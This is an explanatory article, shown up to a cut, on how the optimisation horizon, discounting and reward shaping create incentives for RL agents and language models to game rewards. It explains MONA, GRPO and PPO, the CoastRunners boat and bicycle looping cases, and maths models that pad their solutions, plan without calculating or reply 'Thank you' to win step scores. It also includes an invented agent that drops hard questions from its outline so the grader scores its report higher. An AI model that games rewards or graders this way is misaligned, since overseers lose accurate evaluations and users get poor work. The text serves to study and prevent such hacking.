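# Optimisation horizon and incentives to game intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning agents

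## How a later reward changes an earlier action

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, the agent, by rating its actions with a number, the reward, and making actions followed by high rewards more likely. Many tasks take several actions, and the later ones often build on what an early one produced. The reward for the later work then also changes how the agent does the early work. Designers usually want this, because good preparation should get some of the credit for good results. But it can also teach the agent to prepare badly if that makes the later reward easier to collect.

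Suppose an agent has to write a report on a town's flood defences. It first drafts an outline, and an overseer (the person or model that judges the agent's actions and supplies reward) scores the outline for clarity. The agent then looks up the facts needed for each heading, for which it receives no reward. Finally, it writes the report, and the overseer scores how fully the text covers the headings in the outline. Leaving a hard question out of the outline, such as which streets would still flood, makes a high final score easier to get. The omission doesn't lower that score because the overseer judges the report against the agent's own outline.

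### Return and the optimisation horizon

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current systems the policy is a neural network; for a language-model agent, it is the language model. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the first action to the last. The outline is an intermediate output, which the agent produces partway through the episode and later depends on. A step reward is a reward for an intermediate output or action, and an outcome reward is a reward for the final result.

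RL does not normally train an action on its own reward alone. It uses the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. The sum can also be written recursively as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which makes it easy to calculate backwards from the last step.

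Suppose the outline earns a reward of 0.2, the fact-finding 0 and the report 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted return is 1 for the report, $0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for the fact-finding, and $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for the outline.

| | Outline | Fact-finding | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the step itself | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit with $\gamma = 1$ | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit with $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
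| Credit with a horizon of one | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The last row introduces the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps of reward, counted from an action, that training uses to adjust that action. In ordinary RL the horizon runs to the end of the episode. Myopic optimisation uses a horizon of one, so only the reward for the step itself counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method built on myopic optimisation and notes that such optimisation amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0.

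Suppose the agent can write either an easy outline or a thorough one. The easy outline leads to the rewards in the table. The thorough outline, which keeps the hard heading, earns 0.3 because the overseer rates it slightly higher, but the report built on it covers only half of what the outline listed and earns 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the thorough outline gets 0.8 in credit and the easy one 1.2, so training pushes the agent towards the easy one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the figures are 0.425 and 0.45, so training still favours the easy outline, but only slightly. With a horizon of one, they are 0.3 and 0.2, so training favours the thorough outline.

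That reversal depends on the overseer having scored the outlines in the right order. With a short horizon, the fact-finding also earns no credit however well the agent does it (middle column), so training cannot improve it unless somebody adds a step reward for it.

### How the return reaches the network

Training has to turn these credits into changes in the network. The usual tool for language models is the policy gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces to one line:

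$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \times \Psi_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction to nudge those numbers to make the action more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a score for the action. A positive score makes the action more likely next time, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score further from zero means a larger nudge.

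The optimisation horizon determines which later rewards $\Psi_t$ includes. If $\Psi_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward, the update to the outline includes the report's score. A policy chooses partly at random, so over many episodes it writes many different outlines, some of which happen to leave out the hard heading. Those episodes tend to end with a higher return, and the update makes their outlines more likely. After enough rounds, the agent regularly omits hard headings without ever needing to represent a plan to omit them for a better score later.

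Credit assignment determines how much a later reward strengthens or weakens each earlier action, and the raw return is a crude way to do it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that the estimate gets noisier as the time horizon grows, because the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of the actions before and after it. For example, a lucky search result can make a poor outline look good. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the agent would have received from that situation anyway. If the baseline depends only on the situation, not the chosen action, subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the average update.

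### Value functions, advantages and PPO

The most common learned baseline is a value function, $V(s)$, which predicts the return from situation $s$ if the agent keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the situation where the agent took it. An action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that situation.

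True advantages are unknown, so training has to estimate them. Schulman and colleagues' method, generalised advantage estimation, starts from a one-step surprise:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the reward just received, plus the predicted value of the new situation, minus the predicted value of the old one. The estimated advantage is then a weighted sum of the surprises from step $t$ onward:

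$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The new parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on rewards the agent received versus the value function's predictions.

For example, $\gamma$ is still 1 and the rewards are still 0.2, 0 and 1, and the value function predicts 0.7 before the outline, 0.6 once the outline exists and 0.8 once the facts are in. The three surprises are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and these are the advantages when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which is each step's return minus its predicted value. When $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2.

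When $\lambda = 0$, the formula contains only one reward, but later rewards still affect the update through $V(s_{t+1})$, which predicts all the reward still to come. The optimisation is therefore not myopic. After training on past episodes in which easy outlines led to high report scores, the value function might predict 0.95 after an easy outline instead of 0.6. The surprise at the outline step then rises from 0.1 to 0.45, and training strengthens the easy outline before the agent has written any of the report.

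A $\gamma$ below 1 discards some of the later reward even if the value function is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 distorts the estimate only where the value function is wrong. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues got their best results on a simulated walking biped with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They also found that $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and poor performance.

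Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which became the standard algorithm for training chat models on human preferences, uses advantages of this sort. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) added a limit on how far one round of training can move the policy. PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The limit affects the size of an update but does not change the horizon.

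PPO's horizon can be longer than the segment of data used in an update. The 2017 version can run the policy for a fixed number of steps, far fewer than a whole episode, and update on that segment alone. But the advantage estimate for a segment ends with the value function's prediction for the last situation reached. This prediction stands in for all the reward after that point, so actions in the segment still get credit for later reward.

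### GRPO and the practice of 2026

A value function for a language model is typically another network of about the same size, which makes it expensive, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of a response receives a score. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without one. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 64 in that paper. A reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation:

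$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives this same number as its advantage. If one response out of four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, each token of the right response gets about 1.73 and each token of the wrong ones about −0.58. The update therefore strengthens a false start in the right response as much as the step that solved the problem. If all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes.

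Basic GRPO has the same horizon as ordinary RL with a single reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$. The return is then the same from every step, so every step gets the same advantage, which is the return measured relative to the group. An outline written inside the response therefore gets the same credit as the report itself.

Adding step rewards does not by itself shorten the horizon. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that uses a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so early tokens still get credit for later steps. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) instead gives every segment of reasoning the whole-response advantage, which is based on the outcome, plus 1.2 times a local term. The local term applies only to its own segment and measures how much that segment raised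 the model's confidence in the correct answer.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment up to July 2026, describes language-model agents that call tools and read the results over episodes of 10 to more than 100 turns, with one reward at the end. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. When a wrong tool call at turn 3 leads to a penalty, GRPO applies the same penalty to that call and to the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for any one action is roughly a hundred times lower than in single-turn reasoning.

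Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find the same defaults across the wider field: no value function, credit from the complete episode, and $\gamma$ set to 1 in nearly every training framework. Even a discount of $\gamma = 0.999$ per token would shrink the final reward to about 0.00005 of its size by the start of a 10,000-token response, and it would favour short answers over long ones. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains a web research agent, is a typical case. It uses GRPO with an outcome reward from model judges. A cheaper model grades every answer, and a second model handles the uncertain ones.

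Much of the work that Zhang surveys aims to identify more precisely which turn earned the reward. This precision helps an agent increase its reward, whatever the reward measures. If leaving out a heading raised the report's score, a better credit-assignment method will credit that omission sooner.

### Discounts, cut-offs and foresight

Lowering $\gamma$ and cutting the horizon both reduce the influence of later rewards, but a discount does so gradually. As a rule of thumb from the 2015 paper, discounting drops effects much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. But a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and the weight does not reach zero at any finite distance.

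A large enough reward can outweigh any discount factor above zero. In the outline example, the agent prefers the thorough version once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.45. If the overseer scored reports out of ten instead of out of one, $\gamma$ would have to fall below about 0.14. With a hard cut-off at a horizon of one or two, the report's score has no direct effect on the choice of outline, however large the score is.

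Only a horizon of one removes the indirect influence of rewards beyond the horizon. With a horizon of two, the report's score still trains the fact-finding step. The way the agent looks up facts can then change the reward at that step, which is within the outline's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe this indirect effect as hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimising for the distant reward directly.

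The definition of a step is also a choice. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. By that definition, the whole outline is one step, though it may be several hundred tokens long, so a horizon of one still trains all those tokens on the outline's score.

The optimisation horizon describes the training procedure and does not limit how far ahead the agent can think. A policy trained with a horizon of one may still behave sensibly over long periods. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn to predict one token at a time but can write coherent paragraphs. An agent may also have habits from earlier training, including bad ones. Myopic optimisation removes the pressure towards long-range schemes that comes from later rewards, but it does not guarantee that the agent has no such schemes.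 Ordinary RL can also produce a scheme in an agent that does no planning, as it did with the easy outline.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn the high reward. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot gets a good rating for telling a user what they already believe. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets the high return only by combining at least two steps.

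The easy outline belongs to the second kind. By itself it earns 0.2, less than the thorough outline. A full report built on the thorough outline earns only 0.5. To score 1, the agent must leave the hard heading out of the outline and then write a report that covers the remaining headings.

Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to spot. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and a long sequence can lead to situations no overseer has seen. An early step can also spoil the evaluation of a later one, as the outline does. Each action may look acceptable on its own, since the outline is clear and the report covers it.

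Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on how much the agent does in one step. If the agent wrote the outline and the report in one response and received one score for both, the same behaviour would be a single-step hack, and an optimisation horizon of one step would not prevent it.

When a task has step rewards, the agent may collect them for their own sake, or it may shape an intermediate output so that a later reward is easier to get. Both behaviours can leave the task badly done, but shortening the horizon affects them differently.

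The first failure can occur when the overseer rewards every new draft of the outline. In a ten-step episode with a reward of 0.2 per draft, ordinary RL favours an agent that pads the episode with eight drafts before gathering the facts and writing the report, for a total of 2.6. At 0.6 per draft, it favours an agent that never writes the report, because the last two steps earn 1.2 if spent on more drafts and only 1 if spent on the facts and the report. This is single-step reward hacking, since each draft earns its reward without depending on any other step, and shortening the horizon makes it worse. With a horizon of one, even a reward of 0.2 is enough to keep the agent drafting, because the alternative at that moment is fact-finding, which earns nothing.

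In the second failure, the step reward may fall. The agent that drops the hard heading gives up 0.1 on the outline to gain 0.5 on the report. A larger reward for a thorough outline could remove the incentive to do this, but only if the overseer can recognise a thorough outline and the reward exceeds what the agent would gain later. A horizon of one removes the incentive because the gain on the report is no longer credited to the outline.

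## A racing boat and a bicycle that collected bonuses instead of finishing

The agent that keeps redrafting its outline is an invented example, but the same failure occurred in a real experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner that steers at random seldom reaches a distant goal, so a reward for arriving gives it little to learn from. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. In their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

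Researchers call such extra rewards, which guide the agent while it learns, shaping rewards.

The best-known case came eighteen years later. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go together with finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

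The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

### Why a loop pays

Klassen's lecture simplifies the bicycle problem to a line of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last one. Each move between positions costs 1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. A bicycle that starts at the position farthest from the goal and rides straight there gets a return of 97 (with $\gamma = 1$).

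If we now add a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal between positions, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. Riding one position forward and then back earns 1 and leaves the bicycle where it began. Every extra loop raises the return, so stopping to finish is never the best choice.

A bonus for moving forward makes sense for any single move, but the agent keeps it after undoing the progress and can then earn it again. In CoastRunners, the reappearing targets likewise let the boat earn the same bonuses repeatedly.

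Discounting limits the value of a loop. In Klassen's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, looping forever is worth about 51 and riding to the goal about 103, so the agent would finish. If the goal earned 40 instead of 100, the ride would be worth only about 45 and the agent would loop instead. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls this the problem of "positive circuits" and points out that a loop averaging only 0.5 per step is worth about 50 at this discount, which may exceed anything the agent can earn by reaching the goal.

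### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe from this problem. The designer first gives every situation $s$ a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, which might be higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to the next situation $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this bonus to the reward never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that, apart from harmless rescaling of the rewards, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

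In the bicycle example, let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have 9. With $\gamma = 1$, a move forward between positions still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3. For a loop from position A to position B and back, the bonuses are

$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)] = 0$$

The same happens on a longer loop, because the agent gains each position's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving. The table gives the return for three ways of riding to the goal.

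| | No bonus | Bonus for approach only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The approach-only bonus reverses the ranking of the three rides. The potential-based bonus adds 9 (the goal's potential minus the starting position's) to each ride, so the ranking stays the same.

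The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials cancel except the first and the last. The agent's choices cannot affect the first, $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the potential of the starting situation. In a task that never ends, the term for the last potential approaches zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The returns with and without shaping then differ by the same amount for every policy (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022).

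With $\gamma$ below 1, the bonuses around a single loop need not add up to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the theorem supports the weaker claim that no policy can gain an advantage over the original task by looping.

Tasks that end also require that the agent's choices not affect the potential at the end. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero for every ending. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that this condition often fails in practice, because training commonly cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps. The agent can then gain by being somewhere with a high potential when time runs out. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) proved that, in the common case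 where the only aim is to reach a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that get there within the time limit, despite the cut-off.

Canonaco and colleagues also show that, with a full horizon, adding a potential-based shaping bonus has the same effect on the policy gradient as subtracting $\Phi(s)$ as a baseline. The bonus can therefore make training less noisy, and so faster, without changing the agent's task.

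Many bonuses in current use lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that nothing constrains rewards written by language models to the potential-based form. An agent cannot collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route is best. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can favour longer episodes, just as a reward for each reasoning step can encourage padding with easy steps.

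### When the final reward is at fault

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if the designer would not want that policy. It therefore cannot remove an incentive to game the final reward.

In the flood-defence example with $\gamma = 1$, the easy outline led to a return of 1.2 and the thorough one to 0.8. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 0.5 to situations where a thorough outline exists, and 0 to all others, including the end of the episode. Writing the thorough outline then earns an extra 0.5, but completing the report subtracts 0.5. The returns are still 1.2 and 0.8, so ordinary RL still favours the easy outline.

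A bonus of 0.5 for a thorough outline, with no later deduction, would raise the second figure to 1.3 and reverse the preference. A potential-based bonus could not do this, because it does not change which policy is best. The designer has to change that to correct a faulty final reward.

Whether potential-based shaping could have stopped the boat from circling depends on what counts as the original reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. On that reading, a designer could reward finishing the race and replace the target points with a potential that rises along the course. But in OpenAI's account, the agent learned from the target score, with no separate reward for finishing. If a designer kept that score and added a potential for progress along the course, circling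 in the lagoon would still earn more reward than finishing.

### Shaping with a horizon of one

The cancellation needs a long horizon. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ immediately, but the matching deduction of $\Phi(s')$ comes with the next action. With a horizon of one, training credits the current action only with

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The last term is the same for every action available in $s$, so it cannot affect the choice, but the middle term can because different actions lead to different next situations. The potential therefore helps determine what the agent learns to do, as well as how fast it learns.

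This can be useful, as in the flood-defence example, where the potential of 0.5 raises the immediate credit for the thorough outline from 0.3 to 0.8, against 0.2 for the easy one. The later deduction applies to the report and no longer affects the outline's credit. But if the designer mistakenly gave that potential to the easy outline, its credit would be 0.7 against 0.3, and training would favour it. Under a full horizon, neither potential would have changed the result.

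The better the potential, the shorter the horizon can safely be. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied shaping with an "oracle", an estimate of how well the agent can still do from each situation. An agent with a perfect oracle can act optimally by looking only one step ahead, but one with a poor oracle needs a longer horizon. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trade-off using the "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. Shaping can reduce this number, but it reaches one only when the feedback from a single move is enough to identify the best action. The approval reward in MONA must meet the same requirement.

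### Whether a shorter horizon would have been enough

A horizon of one prevents the looping in Klassen's simplified bicycle example, even with the faulty bonus. At each position, the agent gains 2 for moving forward and loses 1 for moving back, so it rides straight to the goal. It no longer moves back and forth to collect bonuses because training doesn't credit a move back with the bonus that follows it.

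Knox and Stone found the same benefit in experiments where people trained agents with reward and punishment. The first experiment used reward models learned from 19 trainers on a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. Performance was best at low values of $\gamma$. In a second experiment, people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid. Success again fell as $\gamma$ rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with positive total reward.

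Those short-horizon agents did well because their trainers could judge each action as it happened. In the car task, a trainer can reward the car for backing up the hill opposite the goal, knowing that it needs the speed. But Knox and Stone note that the trainer has to micromanage the agent, which learns what to do in each situation but little about the goal.

They also tried a remedy that kept the long horizon. When the robot reached the goal, they sent it back to the start instead of ending the episode, so it could go on earning reward. With this change, agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ learned the grid task about as well as short-horizon ones. When the experimenters blocked the usual path after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ still reached the goal, but none of those with $\gamma = 0$ or $0.7$ did.

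The full bicycle task is harder than Klassen's line of positions for an agent with a horizon of one. A bad steering movement may not cause a fall until several steps later, too late for training to connect the two. A rider facing away from the goal also has to turn for some time before it gets any closer, so if the only reward is for getting closer, the first part of the turn earns nothing. A shorter horizon would remove the incentive to circle, but the agent might then fail to balance or turn around unless the designer also rewarded the right movements along the way.

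A shorter horizon might not even partly fix the boat's behaviour. With a horizon of one step, training would reinforce only the action that hits a target, not steering towards a distant one. If the horizon were long enough to cover the trip between targets, the boat could still learn to stay in the lagoon, because the targets there keep reappearing. Finishing the race earns nothing at any horizon. If the designers had added a large prize at the finish line, training with a short horizon would have credited it only to the last few actions.

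OpenAI suggested changing where the agent's goal comes from. The agent could learn from human feedback, infer a sensible reward from many similar games, or copy human players, who would mostly try to finish the course. OpenAI thought that even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

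## Mathematical reasoning scored step by step

Language models that solve maths problems usually write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before the final answer. An outcome reward, given for a correct answer, doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong, so researchers built process reward models to score every step. When they trained a model on the sum of those scores, it collected step rewards but got worse at solving problems, much like the agent that rode its bicycle in circles.

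### How a process reward model learns to score

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They showed people a problem, a correct solution and a language model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step in the model's solution with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before the mark "correct", and the marked step and all later ones "incorrect". They collected 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions and trained a language model to predict, after each step, whether the reasoning so far was correct.

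The first use for such a model was to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem. Choosing by majority vote gave a wrong final answer 22.3 per cent of the time, and 11.4 per cent of the solutions with right answers contained a reasoning mistake. When the process reward model helped to choose, those figures fell to 14.1 and 3.5 per cent. With a scorer trained only on whether the final answer was right, they were almost as low, at 14.8 and 4.4 per cent. That scorer's scores matched the human labels for steps more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on.

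Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. This produced PRM800K, a dataset that researchers still use to train process reward models, according to Yang and colleagues.

Human labels are expensive, so many later projects generate them automatically. In one common method, a language model tries to finish the solution from a given step several times, for example eight, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A wrong step can pass this test if one attempt recovers from it. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones.

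### From separate steps to a running total

Uesato and colleagues also used their process reward model for RL, treating each step as its own episode. The language model generated 96 candidates for the next step, the researchers kept the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there for up to 15 steps. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions. The optimisation horizon was one step, because they compared each candidate only with others for the same step, and it gained nothing from the scores of later steps.

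This short horizon made results only slightly worse on grade-school problems. The resulting model had a wrong-answer rate of 12.9 per cent and a faulty-reasoning rate of 3.8 per cent, compared with 12.7 and 3.4 per cent for a version that instead selected complete solutions using the scorer trained on final answers.

Later work usually puts step scores into an ordinary return. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, start from this form:

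$$\text{return} = \alpha\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K) + C$$

Here $r_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$, $\alpha$ is the weight on those scores, and $C$ is the outcome reward. In 2022 "process supervision" could mean that each step learned only from its own score, but it now usually means that an early step also gets credit for the scores of all later steps.

Summing the step scores also rewards longer solutions. Suppose a model can solve a problem in three steps that score 0.9 each, or pad the solution to ten steps that score 0.6 each. The sums are 2.7 and 6.0, so training favours the padded solution even though each of its steps scores lower.

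The same reward model would rank the short solution higher if it were used to choose between the two. To make such choices, researchers often use the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution, which gives 0.9 for the short solution and 0.6 for the long one. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) instead treats the step scores as probabilities and multiplies them, which gives about 0.73 and 0.006. A process reward model can therefore be good for choosing solutions and still be harmful as a source of rewards.

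### Emoji, single words and plans without calculations

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model solved 24.9 per cent of the problems before RL and 30.6 per cent after training on the outcome reward alone. When they added the sum of the step scores to the outcome reward, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data and then fell further.

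The solutions had grown much longer, with many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model began with sensible-looking steps that scored above 0.9, then added steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The process reward model had correctly rated these steps as poor, but every score above zero added to the return, which reached 146.42. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a right answer was worth 5 and a step at most 1, so a return that large must come almost entirely from the number of steps.

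They also tried the normalisation that *DeepSeekMath* had applied to step scores, but it only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after two passes through the data and 12.4 per cent after five. When the researchers inserted repetitions into correct solutions, a fixed penalty per step could still give the repetitive version a higher return, and so could dividing the scores by the number of steps.

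In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a different failure with larger models. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K. On their main test of locating the first mistake in a solution, it slightly beat the best earlier result. They then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 per cent on five maths benchmarks before RL. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the average had fallen to about 30 per cent by update 80.

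The model had learned to plan without solving. On a trigonometry problem, for instance, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to apply, but never put in any numbers. General remarks about how to proceed are seldom wrong, so they score well, while a calculation can contain an error and score badly. Summing the step rewards increased this difference, because a planning step also received credit for the planning steps after it.

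### Clipping the scores or taking the minimum

Both groups kept the process reward model and changed how its scores turn into credit. The table shows the credit that the first step of each invented solution gets from step scores under the sum and three alternatives, with $\gamma = 1$.

| | Three steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | 0 | −1.0 |
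| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Clip, one of Gao and colleagues' two repairs, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

No step can then earn a positive reward, so padding never raises the total step reward, and each poor step added lowers it. But a useful, difficult step may also score below the threshold. Leaving it out would then raise the total step reward, and only the outcome reward would discourage the omission.

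Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice they use a smooth approximation, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

As the constant $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. They set $T$ to 0.1 and then summed the weighted scores as usual. In a real solution with three planning steps followed by a faulty calculation, the ordinary sum made the planning steps more likely, while the minimum made all the steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

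Using the minimum step score removes the reward for length but does not shorten the horizon. If the hardest step of a solution scores 0.5, every step before it also gets 0.5. An opening that avoids the hard step, so that no later step scores below 0.9, gets 0.9. The same incentive led the agent in the flood-defence example to leave the difficult heading out of its outline.

With the minimum, Cheng and colleagues' training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. It matched the accuracy of training on checked final answers with about 30 per cent as many updates, and this speed is the main attraction of step scores. But around update 270 the step scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads a solution from left to right and scores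 each step without information about whether anything follows. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed in this way.

This is single-step reward hacking, since one harmless remark is enough to earn the high score. Neither taking the minimum nor shortening the horizon can prevent it, because the score for that one step is wrong. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the training problems, about 800 out of 8,000, did help. Even with these checks, the summed version still collapsed after 25 updates.

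| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Checked answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, minimum, a tenth of answers checked | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The mixed method's advantage comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 per cent and the other two trained versions each scored 60 per cent. The figures are for each run's best saved version, so the third row does not reflect the later failure.

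Two further failures show how hard it is to anticipate what a model will exploit. Cheng and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines. When they used a baseline that happened to penalise solutions with more steps, the model stopped writing blank lines and put the whole solution into one very long step. In another run, they combined checked answers with doubled step rewards. The model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

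### Delta and a horizon of one

Gao and colleagues' other fix, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no step reward because the outcome reward already covers it.

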